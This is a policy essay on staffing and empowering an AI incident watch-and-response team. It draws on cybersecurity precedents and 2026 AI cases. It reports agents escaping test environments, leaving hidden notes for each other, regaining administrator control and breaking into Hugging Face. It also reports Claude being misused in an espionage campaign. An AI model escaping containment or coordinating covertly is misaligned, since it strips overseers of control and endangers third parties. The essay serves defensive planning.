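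More teams soon followed, but they had trouble coordinating across countries and time zones when another worm spread in October 1989. The next year they formed an association called FIRST, partly so that members would know each other before an emergency. FIRST was meant to prevent roughly what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer.

Knowing whom to call doesn't help much if people are afraid of where their information will end up. Response teams deal with this through the Traffic Light Protocol, in which the sender picks a label that sets how widely the information may be shared. British officials devised the protocol in the early 2000s, and FIRST now maintains it.

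| Label | Who may see the message | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the people who receive it directly | A developer can't account for a copy of a model's weights |
| Amber+Strict | Anyone in the recipient's organisation who needs to know | Escaped agents may hold a hosting company's credentials |
| Amber | The same people, plus clients who need to know | A cloud provider's customers may be at risk too |
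| Green | The recipient's professional community, but not the public | Agents have found a new way out of test environments |
| Clear | Anyone | Companies should cancel credentials they have left in public view |

The labels have no legal force, but people mostly respect them because someone who leaks a red message is unlikely to receive another. The labels would ease a problem with the new AI reporting laws, which keep reports away from likely victims as well as attackers. But a label can be too strict. If a head of security receives a red message, the engineer who could check the logs isn't allowed to see it, so an AI team should ask callers for a version it can pass on.

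Since the late 1990s, American industries, including banking, health care and electricity, have also set up information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs. A bank that spots a new attack can tell its centre, which can warn competitors without naming the bank. The centres need steady funding and members with time to act on warnings. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) reports that state and local governments have had to handle more of their own defence after changes in federal support for their centre. Many of these governments have fewer than five dedicated security staff.

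The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main US civilian cyber agency, keeps a list of security flaws that attackers are known to have used, to help people who are short of time. CISA lists a flaw only if it has a standard identification number, reliable evidence of use in attacks, and a clear fix. The list began in November 2021 with about 290 entries, in a year when researchers catalogued some 20,000 new flaws. The order that created the list gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to fix most of the newer flaws on it.

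An AI team could keep a similar list of tricks that agents have used, such as leaving each other notes in shared storage. This would be more useful than a list of everything an agent might do. The requirement for a clear fix would be the hardest to meet, since developers often don't have one.

The 2016 US Cyber Incident Severity Schema ranks incidents from 0 to 5. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use the same six level names, from baseline to emergency, for loss of control. A level 2 incident may affect public safety, national security, the economy or public confidence. A level 3 incident is likely to have a demonstrable effect on them, and a level 5 incident poses an imminent threat to lives, the stability of the government or wide-scale essential services.

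Unlike the AI scale, the cyber scale is tied to a specific action. Incidents at level 3 or above count as significant, and agencies then form a joint group in which the FBI leads the investigation and the Department of Homeland Security helps the victims. Because these roles are set in advance, the agencies don't have to settle them during the incident. However, the scale measures likely consequences, so near misses tend to score low. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have rated 1 or 2 on 13 July, too low for a joint group to form.

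### Log4Shell, day by day

In December 2021, a flaw called Log4Shell severely tested all of these arrangements. The flaw was in Log4j, free software that records what other programs are doing, which developers had built into thousands of products. An attacker who could get a program to record a specially written line of text could take control of the computer. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board reconstructed what happened in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022).

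| Date (2021) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 November | An engineer at Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, emails the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain Log4j |
| 29 November–6 December | The volunteers prepare a fix in public view, without announcing the flaw |
| 1–2 December | The earliest known use of the flaw takes place, apparently a test of the engineer's own example |
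| 9 December | A Chinese security company posts about the flaw on WeChat, and reports of attacks appear on Twitter |
| 10 December | Apache releases the fix early; CISA urges everyone to install it; government analysts score the flaw 10 out of 10 |
| 13 December | CISA opens a public list of affected products |
| 14 December | Apache fixes a second flaw; the internet company Cloudflare sees 400 attempted attacks a second |
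| 17 December | CISA orders federal civilian agencies to deal with the problem within two weeks |
| 18 and 28 December | Apache fixes two more flaws, so many defenders have to update again |

Apache had known about the flaw for 15 days when the news got out. It had decided that a secrecy agreement would be impractical with so many users, and it gave them no early warning. Preparing a response in public can also reveal the problem it is meant to fix. The Board thinks the Chinese security company may have worked out the flaw from Apache's test version of the fix, though it couldn't confirm this.

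Less than two hours after the disclosure, one company saw a jump in scanning for vulnerable machines. CISA had recently set up a group of trusted companies, which sent it 17 analyses that it would otherwise have seen only when they were published days later. CISA shared threat information with the companies through Slack channels. This is probably the best evidence here for building contacts early, although it comes mainly from CISA and its partners.

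CISA also passed on advice it hadn't had time to check, and told readers to verify it themselves. That seems a sensible compromise for an AI team too, as long as the warning is hard to miss. But defenders received too many alerts and advisories from too many organisations, and many of these just repeated others. Defenders also struggled to tell attackers from researchers who were scanning for the same flaw. Akamai, another internet company, attributed only about 57% of the first week's activity to known malicious sources.

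The organisations that coped best already knew where they used Log4j. Most had no list of where they used it, and Apache had no list of users to send them. One federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, about what 16 people work in a year. OpenAI had a similar but smaller problem in July 2026, when it found another version of its models running six days after it thought it had stopped them all. An AI response team can ask developers in advance to keep a current list of where each model is running, including unreleased ones.

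The Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, and attackers used the flaw less than many experts had predicted. It is hard to tell whether the response was the reason, because reporting was mostly voluntary, many organisations didn't record such attacks, and nobody had reliable overall figures. An AI team could face the same uncertainty after every emergency it thinks it has prevented, which would make its budget hard to defend.

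### When the alarms never stop

Analysts in security operations centres, where companies monitor their networks, deal with too many alerts every day, not only in emergencies like Log4Shell. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 people at seven centres, five of them in Britain. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming.

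Some large organisations received more than 100,000 alerts a day and had fewer than 20 analysts. If the analysts split the alerts equally and each worked eight hours, they would have less than six seconds per alert. Software groups and filters the alerts first, so the real workload is lower, but the team then depends heavily on the filter.

The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate, and it includes many alarms where the software worked correctly. The interviewees distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant happened, from "benign triggers", where the software correctly detected what it was meant to detect but the activity had a legitimate reason. At one company, an alarm for a common database attack went off every time a customer bought a "drop table", because those words are also a command that deletes data. The analysts couldn't turn the alarm off, since a real attack would look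 the same.

An AI team should record false alarms and benign triggers separately because they need different remedies. Better software can reduce false alarms, but for benign triggers, someone has to tell the analysts what is going on. One centre investigated a flood of strange traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool. The network team, which sat next to the analysts, didn't know about the tool either. Developers could give a watch team a schedule of their hacking tests, though an alarm from a scheduled test can still be a real warning, as one was on 27 June.

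Alahmadi and colleagues describe how, in 2013, a new $1.6 million system at the retailer Target detected the software that thieves were using to steal customers' card details. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Target's staff had also switched off a feature that could have deleted the software automatically. Many centres do this because they don't trust their tools enough to let them interrupt business.

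The study is too small to show how common any of this is, and the researchers recruited participants through managers they knew. An earlier study found that analysts didn't consider false alarms a major problem. The distinction between false alarms and benign triggers might explain some of the disagreement, since analysts could be tired of alarms without thinking the software is wrong.

Analysts who make the right decision may still be unable to explain it. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 staff at one security operations centre real alarms from their own network. The staff judged 83% of the alarms correctly but rarely gave a correct justification. With so few people, the percentage is only a rough guide. The finding still matters for a crisis team, which will have to explain its reasons to a minister or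 a head of security before they act. The team could require analysts to write down a reason whenever they close a case, which would also let the next shift challenge their reasoning.

### GTG-1002: ten days to investigate

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that somebody was using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations' networks. It named the attackers GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state was sponsoring them. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

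The attackers disguised themselves as a benign trigger by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They also split the work into small tasks that looked harmless individually. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the detection to the sustained nature of the activity, which at its peak involved thousands of requests, several of them a second. A group that sent requests more slowly might have gone undetected for longer.

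Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find a flaw, write an attack, get in and explore the network. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Some of Claude's results were made up, including passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check them.

During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It doesn't name the authorities or say when it first contacted them, and outsiders can't calculate how long victims waited for a warning. The public found out in November, about two months after the detection.

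Ten days is fast for an investigation of this size but slow compared with the attack. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that the attackers mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. Even so, a working day was long enough for at least two of those four-hour sequences, and Claude could attack several targets at once. Banning accounts and warning victims before the investigation was complete was the right decision, because an AI team that waited until it had finished would have given the attackers another week.

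Critics mostly objected to what Anthropic left out. Security companies usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses an attacker used, so that others can search their own records for the same attack. Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the report contained no "actionable intelligence" and described ordinary techniques that existing tools could detect. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* also criticises the lack of indicators. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, credited Anthropic for the disclosure but asked which tasks AI had really sped up and how often people had to step in.

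Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had privately shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This addresses much of the complaint about protecting potential victims, at least those with an agreement, but it doesn't help outsiders who wanted to check Anthropic's conclusions. The lesson for a watch-and-response team is to sign such an agreement with every frontier developer before it needs one.

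Anthropic could see only what happened on its own service. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could have built their own, and wondered whether they wanted to be seen. If they did, the case is weak evidence of how quickly anyone would notice a group that was trying to hide.

### A sharing centre for AI

The US government has proposed an ISAC for AI, which could make such warnings routine. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned the work to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI centre and the White House cyber office, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026 a senior CISA official called the project an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026).

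The matter was still unsettled in late 2026. On 12 November, President Trump's AI task force met to discuss how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), relaying Reuters, mentions no decision. On 30 November, Campus Technology's *U.S. AI Task Force Discusses Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026) still described the task force as discussing the subject.

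CISA may not have much of a role. In August, a report called for the government to treat AI as critical infrastructure and make CISA the lead agency (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). By November, public discussions of the task force had left CISA out. Experts said the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). CISA has spent years building contacts with those operators, and a new group can't replace them quickly.

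The legal protection for sharing is also uncertain. A 2015 law shields companies from some lawsuits when they share signs of a cyberattack with each other or with the government. Congress has repeatedly extended it for short periods, most recently until 11 December 2026. FDD, a Washington think tank, wants a long-term renewal (FDD 2026). The Department of Homeland Security has revived a council where companies and officials discuss threats, but without the liability protection that its predecessor offered (Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*).

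IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using existing centres instead of building a new one. IT-ISAC is itself an existing centre, so it has an interest in the answer, but these centres do have members, staff and working relationships. Companies can also already use a voluntary process for sharing AI security incidents, published in January 2025 (CISA, 2025). The main weakness of this option is that the existing centres developed in response to attacks by outsiders. In July the attackers were a member company's own agents, and a developer may be much less willing to tell its competitors about such an incident.

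### Less time, and more to fix

Attackers were fast before they had AI agents. They started scanning for Log4Shell within hours, and in 2022 they worked out how to exploit flaws in VMware's software within 48 hours of the company releasing fixes. The biggest change from AI seems to be the number of targets a group can attack at that speed.

In its newsletter on AI risks, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety describes reports from August 2026 that state-sponsored Chinese hackers using AI could launch more than twice as many attacks as before. They mostly used DeepSeek, a Chinese model that is less capable than the leading ones but cheap and less likely to refuse. The Center also says that water systems have become more attractive targets. The United States has many small ones, and breaking into any one of them used to take more effort than it was worth. Attackers hit more than 100 water facilities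 in July, although it isn't clear how much AI contributed.

A watch team therefore has to look for patterns across many reports. Each water company may see one minor break-in and deal with it through normal channels, so only someone who receives reports from many companies can see that break-ins are happening everywhere at once. A team can also run out of people before it runs out of time, because each of a hundred small emergencies needs its own phone call.

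Fixing flaws faster also carries risks. *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck*, a newsletter by Linford (2026), reports that bank executives and the National Security Agency privately told Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had caused recent outages. The Cyber Safety Review Board found the same trade-off in the response to Log4Shell, because installing the Log4j fix could itself disrupt a business. More fixes will go wrong when teams have less time to test them.

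### What an AI team can't patch

Engineers who couldn't install the Log4j fix right away could delete the one file that contained the flaw, block suspicious traffic, or take the machine off the network. They could do this because their employer owned the machine. An AI team will usually own neither the model nor the computers it runs on, which makes it more like the outsourced monitoring companies in the study by Alahmadi and colleagues. An analyst at one of these companies said, "We don't have the authority to shut down communications." Some of these analysts also passed on too many alarms because they were afraid of looking incompetent or being fined for missing one.

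Owners can't always disconnect their systems either. *SoK*, a review of AI and critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), points out that operators have to keep services running, often on old equipment and with AI models that a vendor controls. If a power company relies on an AI assistant, switching it off may cause another emergency, so the company would need to have practised running without it.

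Software flaws are also easier to repair than a model's behaviour. The same Log4j update worked on every machine that had the same version. No equivalent update reliably stops a model from looking for ways around its restrictions, so the quickest remedy is usually to stop the model or take away its access. That works only while the developer controls every copy, because shutting down the developer's own machines doesn't affect a copy run from stolen weights.

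The Board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer, even though a fix was available and owners wanted it. Someone who stole an AI model would have no reason to install a fix.

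## What can the team do after raising the alarm, and on whose authority?

A watch-and-response team can rarely stop a model itself, so after raising the alarm it mostly informs people and makes requests. The table lists six steps it might want, roughly from the least to the most burdensome.

| Step | Who can take it today | What a small team can do | How easy it is to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the developer privately | Anyone with a contact there | Do it | Easy: call again and correct the mistake |
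| Tell the government | Anyone | Do it | Fairly easy, unless officials have already acted |
| Warn the public | Anyone | Do it | Hard |
| Limit access to a model | The developer, or a government with the legal power | Ask | Easy for a few accounts, harder for whole groups of users |
| Suspend a service | The developer, or a government with the legal power | Ask | Easy to restart, but users can't get the lost days back |
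| Disconnect infrastructure | Owners of data centres, networks and power plants, or a government with emergency powers | Brief the people who decide | Hard, because disconnection does damage of its own |

A cheap step can be harder to reverse than an expensive one. A public warning costs almost nothing to publish, but nobody can take it back, and it may tell attackers about a flaw before the owner has fixed it. Suspending a service costs far more, but the company can restore it the next day. A team should therefore be careful about issuing public warnings, even though they're cheap. They can still be worth the risk, because they sometimes reach someone the team didn't know to call, as Hugging Face's announcement did in July.

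The team also shouldn't wait for each step to fail before it prepares the next. In the earlier invented example, staff confirm at hour 22 that a model has escaped, a shutdown takes six hours, and containment becomes impossible at hour 36, so the shutdown order has to go out by hour 30. If the team tries three gentler steps first and waits three hours for each, the order goes out at hour 31 and the shutdown finishes an hour too late. If it makes all its calls at hour 22 and officials need two hours to decide, the shutdown finishes at hour 30.

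### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The US government showed in June 2026 that it can cut off access to an AI model within a day. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Anthropic therefore shut off both models for every customer the same day.

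Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. The order relied on export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as an escalation in the US use of these controls on frontier models. Although the order formally only limited access, it had the effect of suspending a service. Before a team asks for a limit on a group of users, it should find out whether the developer can identify who belongs to that group.

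The suspension had significant downsides. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Prompted to Take Down Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reproduces a statement in which Anthropic objected to it. Anthropic said the government had found only a "narrow potential jailbreak" (a way around the model's safeguards), and that this shouldn't be enough to recall a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. Security leaders at NVIDIA, Adobe and other firms also asked the administration to lift the restrictions, arguing that they hampered preventive work.

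The earlier break-even example used a cost of $2 million for a one-day suspension, which is probably far too low for a model this popular. At $50 million, with the other numbers unchanged, the threshold would rise from 2.5% to 62.5%. A team would then need to be fairly sure of the emergency, or expect a much larger loss from it, before asking for a suspension.

The government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of approved organisations, then lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The government can also get results by asking. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that it asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

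### Four plans for an emergency

In the Fable case, officials used an existing law. Several groups have tried to design a purpose-built response, and their plans differ mainly in which stage of an emergency they cover.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, focuses on the time before anything goes wrong. It recommends that Chinese regulators require frontier safety policies, in which a developer promises to take particular precautions if a model crosses a stated threshold of dangerous capability. A Chinese framework from July 2025 has "yellow lines", which call for more oversight, and "red lines", which can stop a model's development or release.

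China's emergency law divides emergency work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, and Zhang and colleagues find that safety policies serve the first two phases. They compare this focus to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. For response and recovery, China has had official guidelines since September 2025 that sort AI security incidents into ten categories and four severity levels.

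Somani and colleagues focus more on when to declare an emergency. They find that company safety policies have no consistent approach to escalation, and that there is no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers write escalation procedures, rehearse them regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

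*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes making CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, the lead agency for AI risks. The White House science office and the National Security Council would jointly run a working group on AI and national security. Officials would write contingency plans for particular scenarios, including one for compulsory testing and information sharing if voluntary arrangements prove inadequate. CNAS argues that these measures would be good for innovation, because a disaster could set AI back as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power.

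The fourth plan starts after a system has escaped. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers only cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and examines what people would have to shut down.

These plans are mostly compatible, but they have different priorities. Zhang and colleagues rely on developers testing their models and stopping in time. Gruetzemacher argues that making society harder to attack is politically easier than slowing AI development. The CNAS plan would probably help a watch-and-response team most at first, because the team would have one lead agency to contact. But it also relies on updating CISA's response playbooks, and CISA's role in AI incidents has since become doubtful.

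Nobody has tried any of these plans in full. But some developers have made the kind of promise Zhang and colleagues want, and in August 2026 OpenAI had to decide whether to keep one.

### OpenAI slows itself down

On 7 August OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have critical cyberattack capabilities. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's safety policy had committed it to pausing development at that threshold, and that it had never before paused any development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that no leading lab had publicly slowed a model over cyber concerns before.

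OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. Right after the Hugging Face attack, it had also stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed them one by one before allowing any to resume.

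No authority ordered the slowdown, but OpenAI was under pressure. TechSpot notes that the announcement came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that didn't slow down. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although in its own post it named the attack as one of two developments that made the work more urgent. Because OpenAI had several reasons to pause at once, the case can't show that a written promise alone would be enough.

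The concern about Astra seems to have been justified. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that, with safeguards off, both models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. But OpenAI alone decided what to pause and what evidence it needed to resume work. An outside team could have asked for more but had no power to require it.

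A response team could copy OpenAI's new rule for alerts. When OpenAI's monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company also aims to send each alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging the activity, so the pause should come within about an hour. In July, agents took about eleven and a half hours to get from the first leak of Hugging Face's data to running their own commands on its servers. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing that the monitored models use.

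This rule might not have stopped the run on 27 June, because the responders could have called the alert a false positive once they traced it to a hacking test. The rule would work better if an alert from a test counted as false only when the agents were doing what the test allowed. The test on 27 June didn't allow the agents to leave each other messages.

### Circuit breakers and escalation

OpenAI's rule is close to what Gruetzemacher calls a circuit breaker, a stop that people prepare in advance and that trips automatically when something crosses a limit. Stock exchanges halt trading this way when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading leaves the safe range. A circuit breaker suits accidents, such as many AI systems interacting faster than anyone can supervise, because the trouble ends once the breaker cuts the connection between them. People can then investigate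 and reset the breaker quickly. If the breaker fails, the system should disconnect by default.

Stepwise escalation is for an AI system that works against the people trying to control it. Officials authorise each step deliberately, and more severe steps need more senior approval. Each step stays in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

Gruetzemacher sorts the measures into three classes by how disruptive they are. The mildest affect no more than a single data centre. The second class includes shutting down whole cloud regions or parts of the internet. The most severe measures cut off power or industrial production, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Circuit breakers are generally a bad fit for these measures because one false alarm would be catastrophic.

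As a guide to when each class is justified, Gruetzemacher suggests that the damage from the incident should be about as large as the damage from the containment. Under the break-even rule, this is a minimum. Rearranging the rule gives:

*act when L > C ÷ (pe)*

If the emergency is certain and the shutdown prevents all the harm, L only has to exceed C. But if shutting down a cloud region costs $1 billion, the chance of a real emergency is 50%, and the shutdown would prevent 80% of the loss, L has to exceed $2.5 billion. Gruetzemacher also recommends preparing food supplies and backup power so that officials would be more willing to order a necessary shutdown. These preparations lower C.

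The quick reset is risky when people mistake an adversary's actions for an accident. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests two days after the 5 July outage, and agents were back online a day later. Escalating would have meant keeping the tests off until someone had checked that the agents had no other way out.

Containing a system also doesn't remove it. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment too early brings the original problem back. Something similar happened when OpenAI's agents regained administrator control on 19 July.

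The framework doesn't explain how to tell an accident from an adversary, a gap that Gruetzemacher acknowledges. The July agents looked like both, since they coordinated in a way nobody had planned and knew their actions were out of bounds. When a team can't tell which it faces, it could ask for a fast stop, as with a circuit breaker, and a slow restart, as with escalation.

### Agreements that wait for a crisis

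Neither method works quickly unless someone has already decided who may stop what. Chatham House recommends "dormant" agreements, which governments draft in calm times and adopt when a crisis creates the political will. Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the treaty protecting the ozone layer to a group of gases called HFCs. A US-led draft had been ready for years before enough governments supported it.

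According to Chatham House, a dormant agreement needs a core that negotiators settle in advance, including the main obligations and how to enforce them. It also needs parts that governments can adapt to the crisis, and it should be able to use existing enforcement bodies.

Kigali is a better model for the months after a crisis than for the first night. HFCs do their damage over decades, so the agreement could still achieve its purpose after a few years of waiting for support. Chatham House's proposal is more useful for the first night. It calls for national emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions set beforehand, letting officials demand data quickly, impose temporary restrictions and activate international contacts. Institutions can also prepare without a treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board, an international body, could extend its existing crisis arrangements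 to financial shocks that AI causes.

A small team can do its own version of this with very little money. It can ask each developer for a contact who is allowed to pause a run, and ask its government which official could order a suspension and under which law. It can also write the request it would send to a cloud provider, and have the provider's lawyers read it months before anyone needs it.

The United States and China have begun to prepare as well. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) had described the talks planned for that month as the first official ones of Trump's second term to deal only with AI. If AI agents from an American lab hacked a Chinese hospital,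 Beijing could easily take it for a deliberate attack. A call explaining what had happened might prevent retaliation. Moscow and Washington set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis for a similar purpose.

The call has to reach someone who can act on it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies on each side can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next steps. The United States sent technical experts to a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. In an emergency, a mismatch like that could waste hours while one side looked for an engineer. The two governments could test the channel with an invented incident to see whether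 the call reaches the right people.

### What 24 countries have ready

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many governments could respond to a team's alarm. The report, whose researchers are mostly from Chinese institutions, looked for public evidence of preparation in 24 countries up to 31 August 2026.

| Capacity | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
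|---|---|
| Spotting and monitoring risks | 16 of 24 |
| Responding to incidents, recovering and learning from them | About 40% |
| Sharing warnings across borders and exercising together | 7 of 24 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 of 24 |
| Controlling how developers deploy models | 5 of 24 |

More of these governments can watch for trouble than can respond to it, though each figure combines several criteria. To qualify on incident response, a country needs an emergency plan that covers AI and some arrangement for coordination, recovery or review. It must also have either held an exercise with an AI scenario or dealt with a real incident. The "about 40%" that qualify may therefore include countries that have never held an exercise.

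The smaller numbers are easier to interpret. All seven countries in the cross-border row have joined at least one multinational exercise with an AI scenario since the start of 2024. The five countries in the last row all have arrangements for suspending, withdrawing or taking over a system, and in each of them an authority has suspended, withdrawn or restricted something. The assessment doesn't measure how fast anyone acted.

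The researchers counted a missing document as a "no", so their results leave out secret plans, and governments often keep emergency plans secret. The researchers also chose countries partly for how much information those countries publish, and warn against applying the results to other countries. Even so, a team shouldn't assume that its own government has a plan. If there is one, the team should ask when officials last practised it.

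### Abuse, capture and some checks

Officials with emergency powers may use them for other purposes, and the June order shows how that could happen. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. A standard that almost any model fails lets officials choose whom to punish. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration. A company in a dispute with officials has reason to fear such a power, though none of this shows that the government acted in bad faith.

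The order also gave the government leverage. The government dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Those commitments may well be sensible, but a company whose main product is offline can't bargain for long, so officials could use a suspension to obtain promises that no legislature has required. They can also do favours by deciding who gets access back first.

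Companies could capture the team as well. It depends on developers for data and for contacts who answer its calls, so it may hesitate to embarrass those companies. A developer could also pass it alarming reports about a rival. The team should record who gave it each piece of evidence, and it needs sources that no developer controls.

One reply to these worries is that governments will act in an emergency anyway, using whatever law they can find. In June they used a rule about foreign nationals, and it cut off everyone. A narrower power, written in advance, might have let officials restrict only the dangerous use. This is a good argument if the new power replaces the improvised one, but if officials end up with both, the critics are right.

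Chatham House wants emergency powers to come with outside scrutiny, limits that judges enforce, and strict transparency. CNAS recommends a permanent arrangement for reviewing incidents. For example, a suspension order could expire after 72 hours unless a second official renews it with new evidence. The June order would have needed five renewals to last 18 days. A log would record who asked for each step, what evidence they gave, who decided and when. People who took no part in the decision would then review the log and publish what they could.

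Reviewers also need the developer's records, which may be deleted. Anthropic keeps prompts and responses for its Mythos-class models for at least 30 days and then deletes them automatically, with exceptions for safety investigations and legal requirements, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. A review that began six weeks later could find the records gone. The team should therefore ask the developer to preserve relevant records in its first message, which takes little effort even if the alarm is false.

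Time limits conflict with Gruetzemacher's advice to keep each step in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone. If an order lapses while investigators are still searching for copies of an escaped model, the search may have been for nothing. Renewal should therefore be quick, needing only a signature and a page of new evidence. If officials have no new evidence after two or three renewals, a judge should decide whether the order continues.

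## How should the team be staffed, paid for and tested?

The team needs someone awake who knows the case whenever a suspension order comes up for renewal or a developer needs a call within the hour. Sentinel, the private group of forecasters mentioned at the start, comes closest to having tried to organise this kind of cover. It watches for all global catastrophes, so it has to divide its attention between AI and other threats such as wars and epidemics.

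### Five forecasters and a weekly brief

Sentinel's software goes through millions of news items a week. Language models make a first selection, and Sentinel says human forecasters then review what is left and assign probabilities to it. Other tools scan X and Reddit.

All this is cheap. In November 2025, Sentinel's leaders put its spending at about $300,000 a year (rai and NunoSempere, 2025, *Sentinel*). About $85,000 of that went to five part-time forecasters, who were paid below the market rate. Until Sentinel hired a junior developer at $3,000 a month, its software took half an engineer's time and about $500 a month in AI model fees.

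Sentinel's Monday brief opens with a coloured square showing the overall level of risk. The square was yellow in all six briefs from 6 April to 11 May 2026, when a conflict between the United States and Iran led the news. It went back to green on 18 May, the day after the WHO declared the Ebola outbreak an international emergency. A single colour for all risks can't show which one has changed. When outsiders reportedly got into Anthropic's restricted Mythos model in April, the square was already yellow because of Iran. An AI team would need a separate level for each kind of emergency.

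Sempere reported in *Sentinel Global Risks Watch* on 20 April that the forecasters estimated a 14% chance of a cyberattack or campaign causing over $15 billion in damage within a year. The accompanying range of 5% to 25% seems to run from the lowest individual estimate to the highest.

Such a range measures disagreement among forecasters, so it can be narrow even when they are all wrong. On 18 May the forecasters' middle estimate was 208 recorded Ebola deaths by 13 June, with a range of 185 to 230. A week later suspected deaths had passed 200, and the new forecast was 870 to 18,000 by the end of June. Recorded and suspected deaths may be different counts, but the first estimate looks much too low, and the forecasters corrected it within a week.

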